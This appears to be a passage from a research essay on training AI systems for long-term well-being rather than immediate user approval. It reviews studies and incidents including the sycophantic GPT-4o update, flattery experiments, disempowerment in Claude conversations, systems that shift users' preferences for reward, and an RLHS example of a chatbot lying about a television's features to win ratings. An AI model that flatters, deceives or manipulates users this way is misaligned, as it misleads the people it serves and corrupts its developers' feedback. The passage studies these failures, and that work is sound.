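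Five of the other objectives leave Bob alone in this example, but each has problems in other cases. Under initial reward, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. If he later stops being one by chance, it will convert him again. Initial reward can also push a person away from his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, even though he loses 10 points per step by his new preferences.

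Natural shifts reward lets Derek's standards develop as they would have anyway. However, if he would have kept wanting to be a poet, the system will still push him into it. This approach also does not help people develop better standards than they would have reached alone. Constrained real-time reward rules out any influence on the person's reward function. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, this leaves doing nothing as the only option. An assistant under this rule could hardly help Miriam question her aspirations, even if she asked.

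A myopic system cannot plan to change someone for a later benefit, but it can still change her by accident. For example, it might show a user clickbait that she enjoys now but that makes her distrust all later recommendations. A longer horizon would help here, because the system would count the lost trust. With Bob, however, a longer horizon makes conversion worthwhile, so no single horizon is safe.

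Privileged reward is the technical counterpart of the fully informed self. If a designer knew which version of Ruth was the right judge, the system could use that version's reward function throughout. But the problem in Derek's case arises again, because satisfying that version might require turning Ruth into someone else.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the person the system could bring about considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, the system picks one for which any alternative that is better for one version would be worse for another. This permits good influence, such as teaching a skill that all versions would welcome. But every version has a veto. If the assistant could turn Ruth into someone who cares only about money, that possible Ruth would object to any help with her application to train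 as a midwife, and the assistant would have to do nothing.

We cannot tell from the rewards alone which objective is right. Bob's rewards would be the same if he were a patient who hated his exercises at first and came to value them after starting. Most people would then want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues make this point with their own examples, and conclude that there may be no definitive account of the best action when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

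### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and try to limit how they do so. They object that doing nothing always passes the ParetoUD test, so a system using the test would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Their proposed system tries to improve a person's estimated well-being subject to five constraints.

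The first constraint limits conflict among a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. The second requires that, at the end of the period, she not wish things had gone differently in some way that was readily available. Other constraints cap how far the system may shift her preferences, forbid it to make her factual beliefs less accurate, and require it to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

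In some cases, one constraint can rule out a change that another would allow. Bob the conspiracy theorist would satisfy the second constraint, since he approves of what happened to him, but his conversion would probably violate the ban on spreading false beliefs. Miriam is content with little, but she might still fail the second constraint because she continues to rank midwifery above her job. However, suppose an assistant slowly convinces Ruth that status matters more than usefulness. Only the cap on influence could rule out this change, because she holds no new false beliefs, her wants no longer conflict and she is glad of the change.

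Kanwal and Tran define the cap by comparing the person's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They measure the distance between the two at each time and limit both the sum of these distances and the largest of them. If the assistant keeps Miriam's aspiration 6 points below the baseline for ten years, it uses 60 points of the allowed total, whereas a change of the same size that lasts one year uses 6. The limit on the sum therefore restricts lasting changes more than brief ones, which is sensible for manipulation but also penalises good teaching. Kanwal and Tran present the limit on the largest distance as a limit on speed, but as written, it restricts how far her preferences may be from the baseline at any time, however gradually they got there.

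The proposal is a sketch that leaves open how to measure preferences, how large the limits should be and which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran say that these choices involve value judgements, and that their five constraints are not the only defensible set. They also admit that comparing a person with how she would have developed without the system works badly when her existing preferences result from discrimination or addiction. With that baseline, a strict cap on influence could prevent Nussbaum's villagers from being told that they could have clean water, which would keep their expectations low.

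## What do today's AI systems learn from user feedback?

Carroll and colleagues prove under what conditions a system would gain by changing the person who judges it. In practice, what a chatbot learns depends on what companies ask people to judge, and when. Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot to draft a message. Within two minutes she has read the draft, liked it and clicked the thumbs-up button. Her rating doesn't reflect whether the message helped, because she won't find that out until Sunday.

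### What the signals cover

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company scores a model's replies during training with several reward signals. These measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written description of how its models should behave, and whether users like it. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

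User reactions also affect which models OpenAI releases. Before a launch, the company gives the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between replies shown side by side, and how much they use the product.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, also trains with a model of human preferences. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say in *Who's in Charge?* that newer methods add artificial training data written to fit a specification or "constitution", but that human feedback still plays a central role. *Positive Alignment* describes one such method, in which a model criticises its own replies against written principles. This makes training depend less on what users happen to like. A principle could even require the model to consider a user's long-term interests. But a model that judges Ruth's draft, like a paid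 rater, sees only the conversation.

Usage figures cover a longer period and can show whether Ruth comes back next week. But they record only what she does, and people can keep returning to something they would rather use less.

### The older case of recommender systems

Designers of social media and video sites faced this problem before chatbots became popular. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a user with two conflicting systems of preference, one impulsive and one reflective. A platform shows her one item after another. If an item tempts her enough, she continues to the next on impulse. Otherwise, she reflects on whether staying is worth her time.

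Suppose Ruth believes, on reflection, that the videos on some site are not worth watching, but after each one there is a probability p that she watches another before acting on that judgement and leaving. She then watches 1/(1 − p) videos on average, which is 2 when p is 0.5 and 10 when p is 0.9. If each video leaves her one unit worse off, her total loss is five times as large at the higher probability, while an engineer who measures success by viewing time sees a fivefold improvement. The engineer would see the same long sessions if Ruth valued every video, so viewing time alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

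Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with what users said they wanted in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They asked Twitter users about posts picked by the site's ranking algorithm and about the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more posts that were angry or hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences instead reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of the opinions they already held.

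Using stated preferences therefore corrected one fault and may have introduced another. Users also judged each post separately, so someone could approve of every post she read in an evening and still think that she spends too many evenings reading posts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that about 500 million people were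 using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the company thought the new signal had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

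OpenAI does not give the weights, but invented ones show how this could happen. Suppose Ruth asks whether she was right to shout at a trainee. The main signal scores an honest reply at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.3 and 1.0:

| Weight on main signal and thumbs signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

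Neither signal has changed its opinion of either reply. The second mixture nevertheless trains the model to flatter her.

OpenAI's checks before release failed in a similar way. Its standard tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

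This is strong evidence that approval can mislead a developer about its own product. It is weaker evidence about thumbs data in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and does not report retraining the model without the new signal. The company also says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback was among the signals it was monitoring that weekend when it recognised the problem.

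### Experiments on flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Across their datasets, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One dataset contained 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with those writers 51% of the time.

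They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels, again taken from cases where the forum had blamed the person asking. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right.

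| Experiment | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the tone of the reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the supposed author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to return to the same chatbot with similar questions. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence. Many described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

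Even a small difference in approval can have a large effect on how a trained system behaves. If people choose the flattering reply 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model scores it only ln(55/45), or about 0.2, higher than the other reply. Unless another reward outweighed that difference, a system that always gives the highest-scoring reply would flatter everyone, including the 45% who preferred the other reply.

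The experiments have limits as evidence that flattery harms people. The researchers left out neutral replies because participants tended to read them as approval. The figures therefore measure the difference between the effects of endorsement and disapproval, and some of that difference may come from disapproving replies making people doubt themselves. In the live chat, the researchers had only one side of each quarrel, so some of the participants who felt more in the right may have been right. Participants gave all their ratings straight after the conversation, and none of the ratings covered their lives as a whole.

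Anthropic says that sycophantic behaviour has since declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it has not disappeared. But Cheng and colleagues measured a preference for flattery in people, so any developer who relies on people's ratings has to account for it.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, a team that included two Anthropic researchers, looked for signs of harm in ordinary use of AI. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, or her value judgements or actions do not fit her own values. They define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. This standard is closer than a thumbs-up to a judgement of her whole life, because it refers to what matters to her.

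A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential: the assistant could lead the user to false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user hands over moral judgements, for instance by asking whether she is a good person.
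- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, for instance by sending a partner a message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, nobody read them. One language model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard with only four levels.

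Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. Rates also differed widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all conversations. Ruth's questions about her sister fall into the riskier group. Her questions about midwifery are probably less risky, because conversations about education and careers also had a rate below 1%.

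A conversation can have the potential to disempower someone without harming them. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor also has this potential, because the patient depends on the doctor's knowledge and prescriptions. If Ruth told her assistant to choose her career for her, the conversation could count as risky even if the advice was excellent. The researchers therefore also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users saying they regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted belief in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the assistant.

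### Ratings before and after acting

To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Approval was below average, however, when the conversation contained signs that the user had acted on a distorted value judgement or taken an action that did not fit her values. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings. A user who is grateful to the assistant for exposing a conspiracy against her has no reason to click thumbs-down while she still believes in it.

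The researchers compared different conversations and did not ask anyone to rate one twice, so these figures do not show the same people changing their minds. They counted expressed regret as one sign of a distorted action, so the low approval in that group partly reflects how they chose it. They also had no record of how users would have rated a different reply. The study is better evidence that users often approve of handing over their judgement than of how many later regret it.

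A preference model does not necessarily reward the kinds of replies that users rate highly. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies scored them. Selecting the highest-scoring reply to each prompt barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model had not simply copied users' tendency to give disempowering replies a thumbs up, but it did little to correct it.

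In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year. The researchers could not tell why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or models may have improved, leaving fewer ordinary failures for people to rate.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

A user's approval right after a conversation is weak evidence of how daily use affects them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day study of 981 people by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group combined one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

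They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, time with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use from 1 to 5. The randomised conditions had small effects. With daily usage time held constant, people using either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people using text (regression coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one) and less dependent (−0.07 and −0.11). People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could choose any topic (+0.03), but less dependent (−0.06).

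Daily time spent with the chatbot was more clearly linked to bad outcomes. People who spent longer with it ended up lonelier (+0.03), more dependent (+0.10) and more prone to problematic use (+0.04), and spent less time with other people (−0.05). The advantages of the voices also shrank or disappeared among heavy users.

The researchers did not randomise how long people talked, so this does not show that long conversations made anyone lonelier. People who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to the chatbot more. Holding time constant also weakens the comparison between voice and text, because the assigned format affected how long people talked (4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice). People who spent equal time in each group may therefore have differed to begin with.

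The study also had no group without a chatbot. After controlling for daily time spent using the chatbot, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. The researchers note that the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

### Evidence of benefit

Users often report that chatbots help them. The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), collected 4,076 survey responses from users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Both the heaviest users and a random sample of others said it helped them cope with difficult situations. Only a minority in either group considered it a friend. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up, so people who disliked the product may have been less likely to take part. Automated analysis of over 3 million conversations found that a small number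 of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. The average effect could therefore be harmless, or even good, while a few people did badly.

Not every study finds a direct link between heavy use and loneliness. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of people who use companion chatbots, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. The two were linked indirectly, through problematic use. People with smaller social networks also used the chatbots more, but the study could not show whether the chatbots had replaced friends or made up for an existing lack of them.

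Anthropic has also examined conversations in which people sought coaching, counselling, company or relationship advice. The feelings they expressed typically became more positive as the conversation went on. This counts against the fear that the assistant usually makes a bad mood worse. But sycophantic replies could produce the same improvement, and the better mood may not last after the conversation ends.

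Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude conversations from April and May 2026, each using roughly 250,000 conversations. A Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced, so most users differ from those who copy out messages word for word. The group also found that friction was often productive, because working out why an attempt had failed pushed people to clarify what they wanted. A user who clicked a feedback button in the middle of such an exchange could be recording only their annoyance.

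An Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude. In its early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, seemed satisfied when it simply helped, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. The researchers observed these patterns without varying Claude's behaviour, so a friendly user may have drawn out a warm reply. The results fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer agreement, but they do not show whether the disagreements were useful.

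### The missing measure

None of these chatbot studies asked people how satisfied they were with their lives. They measured approval, mood, loneliness, dependence, regret or willingness to apologise. Each may affect a person's judgement of her life, but measuring it is no substitute for measuring that judgement. Ruth could become a little lonelier during four months of intensive study for a midwifery course and still think her life had never been better. She could also enjoy every conversation with her assistant and conclude at sixty that she had let it talk her out of the things she cared about.

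Regret comes closest to an overall judgement of one's life, since it is a later judgement of something the person did. But Sharma and colleagues' cases mostly concern particular messages and decisions, and people can regret a message without thinking any worse of their lives. Harman and Wallace argue that people can also be glad of a decision for reasons that do not make it a good one.

A trial could randomly give some people a chatbot and others none, and ask everyone to rate their lives before and afterwards. It would have to be large. In the survey data Powdthavee used, ratings within an income group had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 7,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 300 to detect a difference of half a point.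 Fang and colleagues had roughly 110 people in each of their nine groups. Adjusting for each person's first rating would reduce the numbers needed, but a chatbot's effect on a whole life might take years to appear.

Even a clear result would be hard to use as a training signal. If Ruth's assistant writes her ten replies a day, it writes 3,650 in a year. Suppose she moves from step 6 to step 7 of the ladder in that time. Developers couldn't tell from her one new rating which replies helped, or whether the cause was the assistant, her sister or a new managing partner. A thumbs-up contains much less information about her life, but it is far easier to learn from because it is attached to a particular reply and arrives within minutes.

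## What could an AI system aim at instead of approval?

### Reported life satisfaction

Developers could ask users every few months how satisfied they are with their lives and train the assistant to raise their ratings. *Position* proposes a more cautious version, in which users who agreed to take part would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only if the measures proved valid.

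An assistant's average effect on life satisfaction is likely to be small, so even a comparison of two versions would need many people. A common rule gives the number in each group:

n = 16 × variance / effect²

This again assumes that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose ratings on a 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 2, and a new version of the assistant raises them by 0.05 points on average. This is what would happen if one user in twenty moved up a full step and nobody else changed. Then:

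n = 16 × 4 / 0.0025 = 25,600

If the effect were half as large, each group would need 102,400 people. If people's ratings correlate at 0.5 with those they gave a year before, adjusting for the earlier ratings reduces the original 25,600 people per group to 19,200.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many volunteers, so it could compare two finished models this way. Training is harder because it adjusts a model many times, and nobody can wait a year for new ratings after each adjustment. In The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo note that people care about well-being over decades, which makes direct feedback impractical. They suggest using things that predict long-term well-being but change sooner, such as the quality of close relationships. Models could also learn from autobiographies, long-running studies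 and the judgement of therapists.

*Position* suggests another way to fill the gap, which is to train a second model to predict how things will eventually turn out. Suppose this model expects Ruth to rate her life at 6.0 in December. After a conversation about midwifery it expects 6.2, and after one about her sister it expects 5.9. In December she answers 7. The assistant receives the change at each stage:

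+0.2 − 0.3 + 1.1 = 1.0

The total is Ruth's real rating minus the original prediction. The predictions in between cancel, so even bad ones do not change which course of action earns the most total reward. This technique, potential-based shaping, spreads a delayed reward over earlier replies. As *Position* points out, it does not help decide what the delayed reward should be. It also needs Ruth's rating in December. If she has stopped replying to surveys by then, only the predictions remain, and the assistant could exploit their mistakes.

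There is little evidence so far that ordinary chatbot advice improves people's lives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI system for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. According to *Position*, their well-being did not improve. Systems designed to improve well-being may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a well-being app called Flourish, which improved students' positive feelings, partly by protecting them against a decline, but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or anger.

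Ratings can also rise when a person's life has hardly changed. In *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support* (2025), participants reported significantly higher life satisfaction after a session that included 15 minutes with a talking robot. The researchers suspect that novelty partly explains the increase, and say it is unrealistic to expect one session to change life satisfaction substantially. Training on ratings would reward an assistant for creating similar experiences just before the survey, or for lowering users' standards. Lehman and Ngo's essay in The Gradient therefore recommends using several imperfect measures without making any of them a direct target.

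### Feedback after simulated consequences

A person who rates advice as soon as she receives it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can influence her guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a system for making people too optimistic. In their alternative, the person acts on the advice, a model simulates what happens next, and an evaluator judges the advice after seeing the result. The simulator does not see what the assistant said, so the assistant cannot improve the forecast by exaggerating.

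They tested the idea on shopping, restaurant and course advice. In the shopping task, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or none. Only the chatbot can see every product's features. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that does not meet the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable television scores 1.

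Suppose none of the televisions has 8K, but the chatbot tells Ruth that one of them does. She is 90% sure it is right, and expects a score of 1 if it is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

With an honest chatbot, she would buy nothing, which scores 0. If she gives feedback before the television arrives, she will favour the chatbot that lied. Once she learns that the television lacks 8K, the purchase scores −1, which is worse than the 0 from honest advice.

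For each task, a language model playing the customer supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. When it judged the service immediately, its satisfaction rose during training while the true scores fell, dropping below zero in the shopping task. When it judged after seeing the outcome, both rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested two finished shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant rated the service after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

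| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for the two chatbots, although one served people much worse. Training on hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for false statements, the original model averaged 0.44, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight.

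This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters even when the same evaluator gives it. But the researchers assigned each customer a requirement and could check whether a product met it. Ruth's career has no such requirement to check against. A simulator would have to predict both what ten years of midwifery would be like and how she would judge them. She might also be glad of either career for reasons that do not make it the better choice.

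Hindsight also does not correct the simulator's mistakes, so an assistant could learn to give bad advice without being dishonest. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that multi-stage processes may need more elaborate simulations. The method looks more promising for consequences that arrive within days. For example, before Ruth sends the message to her sister, a simulator could show an evaluator several ways her sister might respond.

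### Flourishing benchmarks

A developer can write down what good support looks like and score replies against that description, without waiting to see the consequences. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 language models on 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters of the questions have fixed answers, and many of these come from existing tests in subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. The rest ask for advice. Another language model, playing an expert, scores the advice using yes-or-no questions, including whether someone could act on it.

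The benchmark covers character, relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning, health, finances and faith. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven results, so a good result in one area can't fully make up for a bad result in another. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100. It scored 88 on finances and 43 on faith. Without the faith result, its overall score would have been about 78.

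The choice of areas therefore matters. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake. He added financial stability as a means of keeping the others. He regards religious community as a route to flourishing, not a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture. The company Gloo directed their project.

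Ruth might choose different areas or weight them differently. The Satisfaction With Life Scale lets her use her own weights, but this benchmark weights all seven areas equally and treats life satisfaction as part of only one. The benchmark also gives credit when a reply about one area supports another. If Ruth has no religion and does not miss it, a model trained to score well might still bring up faith when she asks about pensions.

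Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, show how much a model's score depends on the standard used to judge it. They reduced the test to 807 questions and scored 20 models under both a general rubric and a Christian one, using the same questions and method of combining scores. Scores under the Christian rubric were about 17 points lower overall and 31 points lower on faith.

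Skytland and colleagues attribute the drop to "Procedural Secularism", their term for the models' tendency to avoid religious commitments, put individual autonomy first and use the language of therapy or consensus. A secular reader could accept this description and see nothing wrong with the models. The researchers say the scores measure agreement with a particular outlook, not correctness. Their comparison is good evidence that a flourishing score depends on someone's view of a good life, but it cannot show whose view an assistant should adopt.

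*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) lets clinicians, teachers and other experts help set the standard by proposing behaviours to test, which they must justify with research or established knowledge. The current version has 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. A language model plays a teenager or an adult in six-turn conversations with the model under test, and another language model judges the result. Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests for benefits and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of tests for harms.

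Some of the simulated users put pressure on the models, so these figures do not measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Human experts reviewed a sample, and their majority verdict matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that experts can disagree about when support becomes flattery, and that one group's criteria may not suit another culture.

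Even a criterion that experts accept may not fit what a particular person is trying to do. For a student, the benchmark counts guided reasoning as beneficial and doing the task without teaching as harmful. If Ruth starts a midwifery course, she may want an assistant that makes her work out a dosage herself, but when she asks for a letter to her landlord, she probably just wants it written. None of these benchmarks tracks people over time, which Hilliard and colleagues say a study would have to do to find out whether a model's advice helps them flourish.

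### Values, reasons and roles

Another approach is to ask Ruth what she values and why. The moral graph, proposed by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman in 2024, starts with a chatbot that interviews people about what they would pay attention to in a difficult decision. It turns each answer into a short description of a value. Participants then consider someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and say whether that person has become wiser. Their answers form a network of arrows between values. A developer can use this network to decide which values a model should act on in each kind of situation.

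At twenty-five, for instance, Ruth may have paid attention to whether demanding clients chose her, whereas now she pays attention to whether her clients would struggle without her. Her clicks might show that her choices have changed, but the graph would also record the values behind those choices and whether people see the change as progress.

Li (2026) explains the related idea of thick values, which *Full-Stack Alignment* recommends, in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. A thick value includes a justification that others can examine, whereas a thin value comes with little explanation of why it should guide anyone. Li warns that relying on thin values could turn the effects of manipulation, addiction or unequal power into norms. Ruth strongly wants to see her name near the top of the list of billed hours, but she would not defend that desire if the assistant asked her why it mattered.

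Comparisons are still needed even when people give reasons. Each arrow in a moral graph is someone's judgement that one value is wiser than another, so the arrows can form a circle. The arrows also do not show how good anyone's life is. The values that most participants consider wise may not be Ruth's. A personal version could use only her own answers, but she would have to judge which of her past changes were improvements using the values she has now.

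It is also hard to check whether a model has adopted the values its developer chose. Li describes a 2025 study in which Khan and colleagues examined surveys that measure how well language models match different cultures. In some cases, the apparent match came from the survey's design rather than a stable property of the model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. Li gives the example of hospitals, where nurses may focus on care for the whole patient and doctors on diagnosis, though both share principles such as respecting patients' autonomy. Averaging the preferences of nurses and doctors could hide these differences.

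Suitable norms for an assistant advising Ruth on her career might require it to describe both offers accurately, tell her if her firm is paying for it, and leave the decision to her. It could follow all of these without estimating how good either life would be. But some roles have bad norms. If the firm designed the assistant to support its lawyers by the profession's usual standards, the assistant might treat working every evening as normal.

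A general assistant also has too many roles for one set of norms. *Position* proposes letting users choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. Ruth could use the concierge for recipes and the coach for her career. But the right role may change during a conversation. If Ruth asks for a recipe and then says she hasn't slept for three nights, the assistant needs a way to notice the change and ask whether she wants a different kind of help.

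### Written principles about well-being

AI companies have started to include long-term well-being in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider people's long-term well-being as well as their immediate requests. In its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic.

Written principles are easier to inspect than millions of clicks. People can read them, disagree with them and ask for changes. A developer can also apply them to a reply without waiting to see how Ruth's life turns out. The Gradient essay suggests that communities with different ideas of flourishing could write their own principles.

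But a written principle does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included guidance against sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Other training signals can outweigh a written principle, so developers have to test how the model behaves.

A phrase like "long-term well-being" also leaves much of the decision to the assistant. On almost any theory of well-being, the assistant should correct Ruth's false belief about the midwifery examinations. But if she knows the facts and says she would rather be rich than useful, the phrase doesn't settle whether the assistant should challenge her. The assistant might fall back on opinions common in its training data. *Positive Alignment* warns that such hidden assumptions can push users towards a narrow set of values while appearing benevolent.

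### Is the judgement the good itself or evidence of it?

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) lists six things with which a designer might align an AI system. Li stresses that such targets are distinct and serve different purposes. Suppose Ruth gets a discouraging email from the university late one night and tells her assistant to accept the partnership. The targets would direct it to different considerations:

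| Target | What the assistant would consider |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Her exact words |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant, including conditions she left unsaid |
| Revealed preferences | What her past conduct suggests she wants |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well |
| Interests or well-being | What is best for her |
| Values | What is morally right, by her own standards or society's |

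A whole-life judgement is not on the list. If Ruth has reached hers carefully, it could indicate her informed preferences. On a life satisfaction theory of well-being, it also determines what is in her interests, though on other theories it can be wrong about them.

A hedonist would say Ruth's judgement of her life is wrong if it misrepresents how much pleasure and suffering her life contains. She might enjoy nearly every day and still call her life a failure because she never became a judge. If she instead enjoyed her life and approved of it, an objective list theorist could still say it lacked something important, such as real friendship. Both theorists could use her judgement as evidence, since she knows more than anyone else about how her days feel and who her friends are.

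Hausman treats preferences in a similar way. He denies that satisfying a preference is what makes a person better off, but thinks that preferences can indicate what is good for people when they are well informed, judge competently and choose for their own benefit. People often choose for other reasons. If Ruth takes the partnership to pay for her sister's medical care, her choice may show what she thinks she ought to do and very little about which life is better for her.

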